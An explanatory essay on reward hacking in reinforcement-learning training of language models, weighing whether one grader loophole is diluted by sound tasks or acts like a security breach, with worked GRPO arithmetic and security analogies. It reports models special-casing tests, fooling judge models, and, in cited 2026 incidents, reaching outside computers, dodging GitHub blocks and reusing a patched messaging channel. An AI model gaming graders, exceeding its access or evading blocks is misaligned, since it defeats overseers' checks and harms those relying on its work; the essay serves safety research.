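# When a loophole in AI training is diluted and when it acts like a security breach

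## How training rewards an exploit, and what counts as a breach

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models now rely heavily on this method. In a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe the scored tasks as central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They also cite a press report that one of those laboratories, Anthropic, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such tasks over a year.

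Because the scoring has flaws, a model can sometimes get a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the underlying problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. It drew wide attention in the summer of 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. According to Fortune (2026), both companies named their training tasks as one source of the problem.

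There are two ways to judge how much such a flaw matters. Single-breach logic comes from computer security, where a system with one usable hole counts as open, however many other holes its owners have closed. The other view, dilution, is based on how training works. If one task in a thousand has a flaw, the sound tasks supply most of the training and may weaken the flaw's effect on the model until it hardly matters.

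### The training loop

An *environment* is a training task with its setting and automatic scoring. For a programming task, that means the problem statement, a workspace for running the code, and a set of tests. An *episode*, which many papers call a rollout, is one attempt by the model at one environment. The *grader* is the program, or sometimes a second AI model, that gives each episode a numerical score, the *reward*.

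*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to do mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for learning from these rewards. GRPO repeats the following cycle.

1. The model produces a group of episodes in the same environment. These differ from one another because a language model chooses each next piece of text by a weighted random draw. The mathematics model made 64 attempts at each question.
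2. The grader gives every episode a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the episode's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the text in episodes with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text in episodes with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

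In symbols, for an episode with reward r:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Other methods also reinforce an episode according to how far its score exceeds the expected score, but they estimate it differently. The older method PPO, for example, trains a second model to predict the expected score.

The fourth step limits how far any one update can move the model. It caps the change in the probability of each piece of text and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. It also gives every piece of text in an episode the same advantage, so the update reinforces the whole attempt, including any reasoning that led up to the final answer, and not just the line that earned the reward.

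### Loopholes and reward exploits

A *loophole* is a flaw in an environment or grader that lets unintended behaviour earn reward. A *reward exploit*, or reward hack, is behaviour that uses a loophole to earn reward without doing the task as intended. A loophole can exist for a whole training run without the model exploiting it.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, deliberately built loopholes into programming environments to watch models find them. In one set of 950 problems, the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for the most minimal code that would pass them, and the grader gave full reward to any program that did. One problem asks in how many ways three colours can fill a grid so that no two neighbouring cells match. The examples give the answers 3, 6 and 580,986 for three grid sizes. A correct program would compute the count for any grid. One model instead wrote a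 program that checks whether the input is one of the three example grids, returns the matching number if so, and returns 0 for everything else. For example, it returns 0 for a two-by-two grid, which has 18 valid colourings.

In these experiments, code that compiles earns 0.5, and code that passes either the full tests or the weaker check earns 3 more. In a group of sixteen episodes, the usual size in the study, fifteen might produce code that runs but gives wrong answers, earning 0.5 each, while the sixteenth special-cases the visible examples and earns 3.5. The group average is then about 0.69 and the standard deviation about 0.73. The exploit gets an advantage of roughly +3.9 and each failed attempt gets about −0.26, so the update pushes the model hard towards special-casing.

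If five of the other fifteen had solved the problem properly, they would also earn 3.5, the average would rise to about 1.6, and the exploit's advantage would drop to about +1.3. Each of the five honest solutions would get the same +1.3, because the advantage depends only on the reward. Honest success in the group weakens the push towards the exploit but does not reverse it. If all sixteen episodes use the exploit, every reward equals the average and the push disappears, but by then the model has already learned the exploit. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) notes more generally that learning stalls when the sampled answers are all alike.

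Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of small experiments by a company that sells training infrastructure, estimates that each episode provides about one bit of information, namely whether the attempt scored better or worse than its group. In these experiments, three conditions drove the growth of an exploit. First, the model must already produce the behaviour some of the time, even if very rarely, because a loophole that no episode uses has no effect on training. Second, the episodes in a group must differ in whether they contain the behaviour. Third, the reward for the intended task must not dominate the update. While the model can still raise its score by getting better at the task, that progress can hold the exploit back, but the exploit takes over once the model has mastered the task or if the task is out of its reach.

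The usual measure of reward hacking is the *hack rate*, the share of sampled episodes in which the model uses a reward exploit. The *baseline rate* is the hack rate before training starts. *Onset* is the training step at which the hack rate passes a stated level, which Deng and colleagues set at 50%.

A hack rate depends on the rule for what counts as a hack, and the rules differ even within one study. For the environments with visible examples, Deng and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if it passed every example and failed every other test. A sloppy program that passed a few of the other tests went into a separate category. In their second set of environments, the prompt mentioned a testing function without showing it, and a model could write its own version for the grader to run. There they counted a rigged testing function as a hack even if the rigging failed or the solution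 underneath was correct. Hack rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, but the trend within one run, under one rule, is much safer to interpret.

### What a breach is

In security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a system, and an incident is an event. Most of the official definitions in NIST's *Computer Security Incident*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describe an occurrence that harms or threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or that violates security rules. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual count of cases from almost a hundred contributing organizations, uses "breach" more narrowly, for an incident in which an unauthorized party demonstrably obtained data. An attack that only knocks a website offline is usually an incident but not a breach. In finance and insurance, Verizon counted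 3,809 incidents, of which 1,300 involved confirmed disclosure of data. NIST's *Privacy Breach* uses a broader definition that includes cases in which an outsider only potentially had access.

These definitions all count events, so an unpatched server that nobody has attacked is a vulnerability and would not appear among Verizon's 22,000 breaches. Single-breach logic judges a system by its vulnerabilities, before any attack has happened, because of the harm an attacker can do after getting through. Exploited vulnerabilities are now the most common way in, at 31% of breaches in Verizon's data, and the consequences can follow almost at once. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reports that the median time between a first intrusion and the hand-over of access to a second criminal group fell from more than eight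 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. With so little time to react, a defender has good reason to treat the vulnerability itself as the emergency.

Organizations do not meet this standard, so single-breach logic describes how to judge a system more than how people run one. Verizon found that in 2025 organizations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use, and the median fix took 43 days.

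An exploit is usually harmless during training itself. The program that returns 0 for a two-by-two grid runs once in an isolated workspace, earns its reward and is logged, and nobody will use it to count colourings. But training also changes the model's parameters, which makes the same behaviour a little more likely next time, possibly in places where someone depends on the result. The harm comes from this tendency, which can be weaker or stronger. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, one coding model's rate of exploit-like behaviour on programming problems from outside its training tasks rose from 4% to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

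### A training loophole beside a security hole

Attackers look for security holes on purpose. In manufacturing, Verizon attributes 95% of breaches to outsiders and finds a financial motive in 87%. Such an attacker can ignore a hundred well-defended entrances and use the one that is open. An ordinary training run has no such adversary. Exploits turn up through random variation between episodes, which the developer supplies and spreads over sound and faulty environments alike. Deng and colleagues found that raising the number of episodes per problem could make exploitation start earlier, presumably because more attempts give a rare exploit more chances to turn up. This difference between attackers and training is the best reason to expect dilution, but it weakens to the extent that a model works out how its grader operates and steers towards the flaw.

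A single success gives an intruder all of the data or access immediately, whereas a single rewarded exploit changes the model only slightly. In Deng and colleagues' standard setting, an update draws on 256 episodes from sixteen problems, and a run consists of a few hundred updates. An exploit can have the largest advantage in its group and still contribute little to the model's overall change. It matters only if later episodes repeat it and the grader rewards it again.

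Victims of a breach often learn of it late, and from somebody else. Mandiant reports that in 2025 the victim's own staff noticed first in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days. An AI developer starts from a far better position because its training system produces every episode and can store it. Deng and colleagues kept more than 19 million episodes, with rewards and labels. But the developer still needs a detector that recognizes the exploit in those episodes. Deng and colleagues' detector worked because they had planted the loopholes and knew what to look for. Anthropic, assessing its own models' unauthorized intrusions of 2026, concedes that its checks before release did not reveal the potential for misconduct that severe, and that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

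Victims cannot take back stolen data, and attackers increasingly prevent them from repairing the rest. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that now delete backups and attack the systems a victim would need for recovery. A training run is easier to reverse. The developer can stop it, return to a copy of the model saved before the hack rate rose, repair or remove the faulty environment, and train again. For today's smaller models this takes little computing, about 49 hours of processor time per run for the larger of the two models in Deng and colleagues' study. At the scale of a leading laboratory it is expensive but possible, as long as somebody notices the hack before release. Going back to an earlier copy would not undo damage outside the training system, such as the intrusions described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which models reached real computers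 through a misconfigured test environment.

The question is when sound training keeps a loophole's effect small, and when one loophole, or one use of it, does harm that no amount of sound training makes up for.

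## The case for counting how often an exploit is rewarded

The dilution view holds that developers should judge a loophole by how many times training rewards its use, and that they can learn little from its existence alone. Few people defend this as a general position. Its premises come from separate papers, most of them about something else, and the case for it is strongest when they are combined.

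### An exploit that never turns up

A loophole that no episode uses has no effect on training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found*, 2026) tested how far this protects a model when the grader is badly flawed. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with a second model judging the answers. Some judges accepted worthless replies as correct, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", and one accepted the brace on 63% of problems.

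Anyone who examined only that judge would have called it broken. But the model hardly ever gave such replies. Of 174,760 answers it wrote before training, 19 fell into any of the 14 kinds of worthless reply that the researchers tracked. When they trained it against the judge with the 63% flaw, it produced 5 such replies in 76,800 episodes, and none of the exploits took hold. (An exploit took hold, by their rule, once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two checks running.)

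Lyu and colleagues got exploitation only when they first mixed the replies into a short round of ordinary fine-tuning. In their core experiments, a reply that made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples took hold in none of 112 tries, and one that made up 4% took hold in 7 of 112.

They then calculated exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits in each update, by multiplying the number of episodes by the rate at which the model gives the reply and the rate at which the judge accepts it. An exploit took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. The reply that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. Exploits took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded episodes, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. The evidence is limited to one small model, 300 updates per run and replies that the researchers had planted,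 but within those limits exposure predicted which exploit would take hold first better than the judge's acceptance rate did.

### The count and two cases

The same multiplication works for a whole training run:

rewarded exploits = episodes × faulty share × hack rate in faulty environments

The *faulty share* is the fraction of training episodes in environments where the exploit works. The formula assumes that every attempt at the exploit fools the grader. If some attempts fail, the result must also be multiplied by the success rate.

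Suppose a run has 1,000,000 episodes, spread evenly over 1,000 environments, so that each environment gets 1,000.

| Faulty environments | Faulty share | Hack rate there | Rewarded exploits | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 10% | 30% | 30,000 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

If one usable hole is enough to compromise a run, the first two runs are both compromised, since each has one. But the number of rewarded exploits differs between them by a factor of 30,000, because the number of faulty environments differs by a factor of 100 and the hack rate by a factor of 300.

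The bottom row is the core of the dilution argument. Even if the model comes to exploit the single faulty environment every time, that environment can supply at most a thousandth of the training. It is less clear that 1,000 rewarded exploits are few. Lyu and colleagues' exploits needed fewer, although they could earn reward on problems throughout the run, while these 1,000 would all come from one task.

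The hack rate in the formula is an average over the whole run, so a developer knows it only after the run ends. The baseline rate, measured before training, is a poor substitute. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher baseline rate could take substantially longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate, and that the same starting model behaved very differently when they changed the order of the tasks or the learning rate.

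Rewarded exploits also differ in how strongly they affect training, because the advantage depends on how the rest of the group did. In a group of eight where a share q of the episodes earns the reward, each rewarded episode has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). On Lyu and colleagues' hard problems, the vulnerable judges at first accepted about a fifth of all answers, for an advantage of nearly 1.9. On the easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, for an advantage of about 0.7. Exploits took hold only on the hard problems. An exploit also has to earn more reward than the model's ordinary answers. A judge accepted one planted reply, a fake system message, on 30% of problems, but it was already accepting 26% of everything the model wrote, and the fake message never spread. So a plain count overstates the danger of a loophole where the model mostly succeeds honestly and understates it where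 the model mostly fails.

### How much error sound training absorbs

A rare exploit still pushes the model in the wrong direction, so dilution works only if the rest of the training outweighs that push. There is good evidence that it does when the errors are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short programming problems and inverted the scores of randomly chosen groups, so that failures earned reward and successes did not. With 20% of groups inverted, the model's score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the score from clean training. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% and above it was substantially lower. Given the uncertainty in these results, the losses could be somewhat larger.

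Inverting a group reverses every advantage in it, so if a share p of groups is inverted, the average push is (1 − 2p) times what it would be with no inversions. With 20% of groups inverted, the model still gets 60% of the push, in the right direction.

But Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model met a problem, and they point out that this does not represent a grader with a lasting blind spot. A loophole is that kind of error, since it rewards the same behaviour every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, came closest to a direct test. Zhang trained small coding models twice on the same 250 problems, once with the problems' original tests, about three each, and once with about a hundred stricter tests each. The original tests let some wrong programs through on every attempt, which inflated the training score by 8.37 points. On new problems, however, the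 models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set before the experiment. The share of wrong programs that earned reward did not grow over 400 updates.

This is the best evidence that a real flaw in a widely used set of tests can be diluted. The flaw is a mild one, though. The rewarded programs read like honest attempts that happened to be wrong, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. In the largest group of these programs, all 55 were different, so training had no single trick to reinforce. Zhang limits the claims to 400 updates and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

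The results are different when there is only one trick. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a grader that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start its answers with it and still did the arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began writing pieces of code followed by an invented result. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*. In these experiments, a flaw could ruin training even if the grader made very few errors at the start.

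Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and found the same division. Random errors mostly slow learning, and lasting errors that the model cannot learn to trigger do limited or gradual damage. Errors that it can learn to trigger may halt or reverse its progress. They add that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and none covered long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

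These collapses show that a loophole can't be judged by its initial error rate. They are weaker evidence against counting how often an exploit is rewarded. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the magic word worked on every problem, so there was no sound training to dilute the exploit. Prime Intellect's planted words also worked in every episode. Much of the laboratory evidence for runaway exploits comes from setups like these, so we can infer little from it about a loophole in one environment out of a thousand. The section on how many environments one loophole opens covers how large the faulty share must be before dilution fails.

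### Contained episodes and kept records

Cheating in training usually harms no one, because the episode runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Anthropic reports some evidence that this barrier holds. After the incidents of summer 2026, it searched the records of recent internal evaluations, which run in similar sandboxes, and found no case in which a model had broken out to reach outside systems. It did find that models had used flaws in misconfigured sandboxes, but without compromising anything outside. A later section covers cases in which the barrier fails and an exploit does harm beyond training.

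The records also give developers a chance to repair the environment before the exploit has earned much reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training AI agents on collective rewards. Its developers checked their environments before the run, used the episodes to audit them during it, and made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments. Some widely used public environments leaked the answer. One had left reference solutions on a separate branch of the code inside the model's own workspace.

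Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it saw signs of reward hacking in the training of a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training. A defender of dilution would say this is how things should go, with three days of computing lost to the exploit.

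The same account shows that repair can fall short. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and its human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automated monitors. During a freeze of about a month, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its training mix. The flags covered broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so 10% is not the share affected by any one exploit. Even so, a real training mix may look more like the worked case with 100 faulty environments than the one with a single flaw.

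Closing a loophole may also just lead to a different exploit. When Lyu and colleagues changed the rules so that the judge rejected the leading exploit, another took hold only 10 or 20 updates later than the first had.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The most careful argument for looking at averages comes from Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), though it is not about loopholes. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to start with a simpler version of the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only average behaviour matters over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system behaves badly on unfamiliar inputs, retraining corrects it while the losses are still small, so nobody has to foresee every difficult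 case.

His formal version uses three quantities. T is the number of decisions the system makes. The most that any single decision can change the expected outcome is ρ. The delay k is the number of decisions that pass before the developers can deploy a system trained on the latest data. The goal is that the system's total result should fall short of a fully aligned system's by no more than about

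ρ × k × √T

up to a constant factor. Because the shortfall grows with the square root of T, the average loss per decision shrinks as decisions accumulate. Suppose ρ is 1 and k is 100, and ignore the constant. Over 10,000 decisions the allowed shortfall is 10,000, or 1 per decision, which is the worst possible result and hence no guarantee. Over a million decisions it is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. The bound is useful only if ρ × k, the damage the system can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for simple, well-behaved learning problems. Neural networks are not among them, and Christiano argues only that something similar should hold.

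Contained training episodes fit this description fairly well. One exploit in a sandbox has very little effect, so ρ is tiny. The developer trains on the same episodes the model produces, and can restore a saved copy of the model if a correction comes late.

However, the argument applies to loopholes only if change is slow compared with the developer's reactions and no single episode does anything irreversible. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the share of answers containing a planted word rose from almost none to about half in roughly 20 updates, so a team that checks the records every hundred updates would find that the exploit had already fully spread. Christiano's own condition is that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

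Retraining also has to continue, and the analogy is weakest on this point. Christiano's derivation assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision is. He introduced the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding that measure, and a loophole is a flaw in the measure. Further training with an unrepaired grader strengthens the exploit. More training helps only if someone has fixed the grader, or if enough sound environments give the same behaviour a low score.

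Christiano also argues that low stakes do not guarantee safety. Even if every big change takes thousands of small steps, he says, the world could still deteriorate badly if people cannot understand those steps. Defenders of the frequency view can share this concern, since counting should reveal problems such as thirty thousand rewarded exploits that are each harmless in their sandboxes.

### What the count takes for granted

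The run with one faulty environment is as harmless as its single rewarded exploit suggests only if the hack rate there stays near 0.1%. That is far from certain when training rewards every success: Prime Intellect's rarest word appeared in 0.16% of answers at first and in 47.7% after 100 updates. The loophole also has to be limited to that environment. If it is in grading code that a hundred environments share, the developer has only one bug to fix, but 10% of the environments are faulty.

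The count is also reliable only if the model learns nothing broader than to cheat in that task. If a few rewarded exploits teach it something more general, such as that getting the score matters more than doing the work, their number will understate the change. Anthropic's rolled-back model had already carried the habit of addressing a reviewer from the environments where it learned it into situations with no reviewer. The count also gives every rewarded exploit the same weight, whether it special-cases a test or attacks someone else's computer.

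## The case for treating one loophole as a breach

A security engineer cares little about a system's average quality, because an attacker picks its weakest point. The case for treating one loophole as a breach is that the same reasoning applies to training, where optimisation makes huge numbers of varied attempts and so does much of the searching for weak points that an attacker would do.

### The lowest point of the wall

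In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian uses a walled city to compare three ways in which several people's efforts can combine to protect a system. In the total effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of all the builders' efforts. In the weakest link case, the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, so only the smallest effort counts. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters. Varian took the three cases from Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work on public goods, which are goods such as defence that people enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for them.

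The dilution view treats a training run as a total-effort problem, in which the outcome depends on the average quality of the environments. Single-breach logic treats it as a weakest-link problem, in which the outcome depends on the worst environment. If a run has 999 sound environments worth 1 each and one worthless environment worth 0, the average quality is 0.999 and the minimum is 0. People can therefore agree on the quality of every environment and still disagree about whether the run is safe.

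The choice also changes what happens as a system grows. In Varian's model, each builder works until more effort would cost him more than it is worth. If all the builders value the city equally, reliability under total effort depends on the builder with the lowest costs, because the others leave the work to him, while under weakest link it depends on the builder with the highest costs. Adding builders at random tends to lower the lowest cost and raise the highest, so total-effort systems get more reliable with size and weakest-link systems get less reliable. (If the builders are identical, the weakest-link system's reliability doesn't change.) On the weakest-link view, a developer who adds environments faster than it can check them, as Anthropic did by spring 2026, would be making its training less safe, even if the new environments were better on average than the old ones.

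Repairing the weakest point only moves the problem. When British banks began requiring a chip and a PIN, fraud with cloned, lost and stolen cards fell inside the country, as the banks had expected. But *The Iterated Weakest Link* describes how quickly criminals then took their cloned cards to foreign cash machines that didn't check for a chip. AI agents have behaved similarly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked agents from certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. It also reports that after OpenAI patched an internal system through which its models had been passing messages, the models found a new way to use it within days.

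### Finding one bug and finding all of them

The weakest-link model shows why one hole matters, but not why a careful defender would fail to close it. The best-known argument on that point is in Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, imagines a large program with a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. Brian's job is to find the bugs before Paddy does.

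If a program has a million bugs and each turns up once in a billion hours of testing, a tester finds one about every thousand hours. Paddy has a day job and manages 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of experts and the help of allied governments, which give him the equivalent of 10,000,000 hours.

| | Paddy | Brian |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing in a year | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
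| Bugs found in a year | 1 | about 10,000 |
| Share of all bugs found | 0.0001% | about 1% |

Brian does ten thousand times as much testing as Paddy but has only about a 1% chance of knowing about Paddy's bug. (Anderson says that Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance, but that would take 100,000,000 hours of testing. The correct figures make his argument stronger.) The chance that Brian has found any given bug after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/1,000,000,000), so he needs about 2.3 billion hours in the year, or 2.3 million times Paddy's effort, for a 90% chance of knowing Paddy's bug.

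Anderson considers three ways the defender could overcome this disadvantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, but he can probably find them. A single repair might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler could if half the bugs were of one type. Or engineers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to find every bug in it. Anderson doubts that commercial vendors will do this, because it makes their product harder to build on.

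More testing improves reliability only slowly. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* uses a result from the study of software reliability, that after t hours of testing and repair the failure rate is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was at the start. Making a program ten times more reliable therefore takes ten times as much testing. The result assumes that the bugs are numerous and independent, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. Some real data support the slow decline. Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found that for two old operating systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, the decline was much slower than earlier work had suggested.

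If bugs resemble one another, the statistics fail, and the defender can be badly hurt. Anderson's example is the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. For most of two decades, hardly anyone outside the industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more attacks quickly followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

### Training as a search

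A training run makes attempts much as Paddy does, only far faster. If each episode has a probability p of containing a working exploit, the probability that at least one of n episodes contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.01% and n = 10,000, this comes to about 63%. An exploit rare enough that a developer might reasonably call it negligible is therefore more likely than not to turn up.

The same formula shows how weak a check before training can be. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 episodes in an environment to look for exploits, then trains in it for 10,000. The check has about a 10% chance of including the exploit even once. To reach 95%, the developer would have to sample about 30,000 episodes, three times as many as in training, and would still have to recognise the exploit when it appeared. The developer has the same problem as Brian, but can also read the records of the training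 episodes, which Brian cannot do with Paddy's work.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Episodes from a fixed model meet these assumptions better than most cyberattacks do. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that copies of one computer worm use the same technique, so against a given target they usually all fail or all succeed, and a million attempts amount to roughly one. Because language models vary their attempts, Lohn expects AI to make the number of attempts matter more in cyberattacks.

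But the consequences of finding an exploit once depend heavily on what happens to the episode afterwards. Best-of-n selection, a common way to use a grader, involves no training. The model writes n answers, the grader scores them, and the user gets only the one with the highest score. If the exploit outscores every honest answer, the probability that the user gets an exploit is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that any one answer is an exploit. When p is 0.01% and n is 10,000, the user gets an exploit about 63% of the time. The other 9,999 answers don't dilute it, because the selection discards them.

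Even with best-of-n selection, the exploit matters only if it is selected. If the grader gives honest solutions the same top score, and half the answers are honest solutions, the exploit is one of about 5,001 top-scoring answers, and a random choice among them picks it about 0.02% of the time. So best-of-n selection is most dangerous where honest work cannot reach the top score, because the task is too hard or because the flaw allows impossibly high scores.

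Gradient training, the kind of loop the first section described, makes behaviour like the winning episode somewhat more likely, rather than outputting the episode itself. If one rewarded exploit raises the odds of the behaviour by a tenth, a hack rate of 0.01% becomes 0.011%, and the chance of seeing the exploit in the next 10,000 episodes rises from 63% to about 67%. The model still almost never cheats. If every later success had the same effect and nothing counteracted it, the hack rate would reach 50% after about 97 successes, spread over some 110,000 episodes.

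The 10% is arbitrary, and real updates vary, but the model keeps each such change, whereas best-of-n selection doesn't change the model. Rogero calls it almost a tautology that successful cheating during training strengthens the tendency to cheat. The next section covers experiments on how often rare exploits have become common.

### Almost every scoring rule is hackable

An automated search can do harm only if there is a loophole to find, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) proves that, in principle, there nearly always is one. It compares a true reward, which expresses what the designers want, with a proxy reward, which the model receives in training. A policy is a rule that sets how likely the model is to take each action in each situation. The paper calls the two rewards unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises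 the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct program and 0 for anything else, while the proxy reward, given by a grader, is also 1 for programs that special-case the visible tests. A model that solves half of its problems and fails the rest averages 0.5 on both rewards. A model that solves 40%, special-cases 30% and fails the rest averages 0.4 on the true reward and 0.7 on the proxy. Moving from the first model to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable.

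Skalse and colleagues showed that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in two trivial cases: either one reward is the same for every policy, or the two rank all policies in the same order. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. We can therefore picture policies as points in a region, where each non-constant reward increases fastest in one direction. Unless the two rewards' directions coincide, some change in policy always raises one reward and lowers the other.

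This theorem is the best theoretical support for the security view, since it means that patching will not produce a perfect grader unless the patches make it equivalent to the true reward. But it only concerns which policies exist, not how likely training is to reach a bad one or how much true reward the model would lose there. The same paper also proves that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for a finite list of policies. A training run produces only a finite sequence of models, a few hundred in the smaller experiments, all descended from one starting point. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a particular grader is unsafe during the run, although it may be. Lyu and colleagues' judge was hackable, since it accepted a lone opening brace, but the model they trained against it did not learn to exploit it.

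The theorem also makes single-breach logic hard to use as a practical test. If nearly every imperfect grader is hackable in this sense, almost every environment will count as hackable, and the developer still won't know which ones to repair.

### Intrusion as a chain of steps

Security specialists have also objected to the idea that one hole is enough. One of the most influential objections comes from a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* divides an intrusion into seven steps, called the kill chain. The intruders choose a target, build a malicious file around an exploit, deliver it, trigger the exploit, install software that lets them stay, open a channel for sending commands, and then steal or damage what they were after. They must complete all seven steps, so a defender can stop the intrusion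 by blocking any one of them.

On this account a vulnerability opens up only one step. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of a group that tries to break in three times in seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and, while analysing the attempt, discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the group uses the same exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route, which get past the defences at those two steps, but another defence stops it. By June the defenders have protections at most of the steps. An intruder with a new exploit can still fail by reusing old tools at other steps.

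Lohn calculates how layered defences affect the chance of a breach. If an attempt has to get past k independent defences, and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one breach in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p^k)^n. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of a breach. To keep the chance that low against a million attempts, the defender needs about 25 such defences. That is two and a half times as many defences for 200,000 times as many attempts.

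Similarly, if an independent monitor catches 99% of the rare exploit's uses in training before they earn reward, the chance that the exploit is rewarded in at least one of 10,000 episodes falls from 63% to about 1%. Independence matters because a monitor that the exploit always fools adds no protection, and a second AI grader may well share the first one's blind spots. Because an exploit is usually the same trick repeated, a monitor is more likely to catch nearly all of its uses or nearly none of them than to catch a steady 99%.

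Lohn also considers attackers who learn, which is closer to what training does. In this version, a defence that fails once stays broken for that attacker, who can therefore defeat the defences one by one. Getting through fifteen defences that each fail one time in twenty takes about 285 attempts. The defender's protection is the chance of detecting an attempt. If that chance is 5% per attempt, and the defender responds to detection by repairing everything the attacker broke, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers succeeds is less than 5%.

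Whether training resembles this learning attacker depends on how the grader gives reward. If the grader rewards each check the model passes, the model can learn to defeat the checks separately. If it gives reward only when the model passes all of them, an exploit that defeats three checks out of four gets nothing, and training has no partial success to build on. But honest partial progress also gets no reward, which makes hard tasks harder to learn.

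Several things also have to happen before a training exploit can harm someone after the model's release. Training has to reward the exploit often enough to change the model, the developer's checks have to miss the change, and the model has to behave the same way in real use. Preventing any one of these steps prevents that harm, which is a reason to work on monitoring as well as on the loopholes. There are far fewer steps if the exploit reaches a real computer during the training episode, as in some of the 2026 incidents that a later section examines.

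### Why most weak targets are never hit

If one weakness were enough to make someone a victim, most people on the internet would be victims. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) observe that most users come through each year apparently unharmed, although many have poor security. They argue that an attacker who goes after large numbers of people faces a sum-of-effort defence rather than a weakest-link one, because he has to make money across everyone he attacks. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

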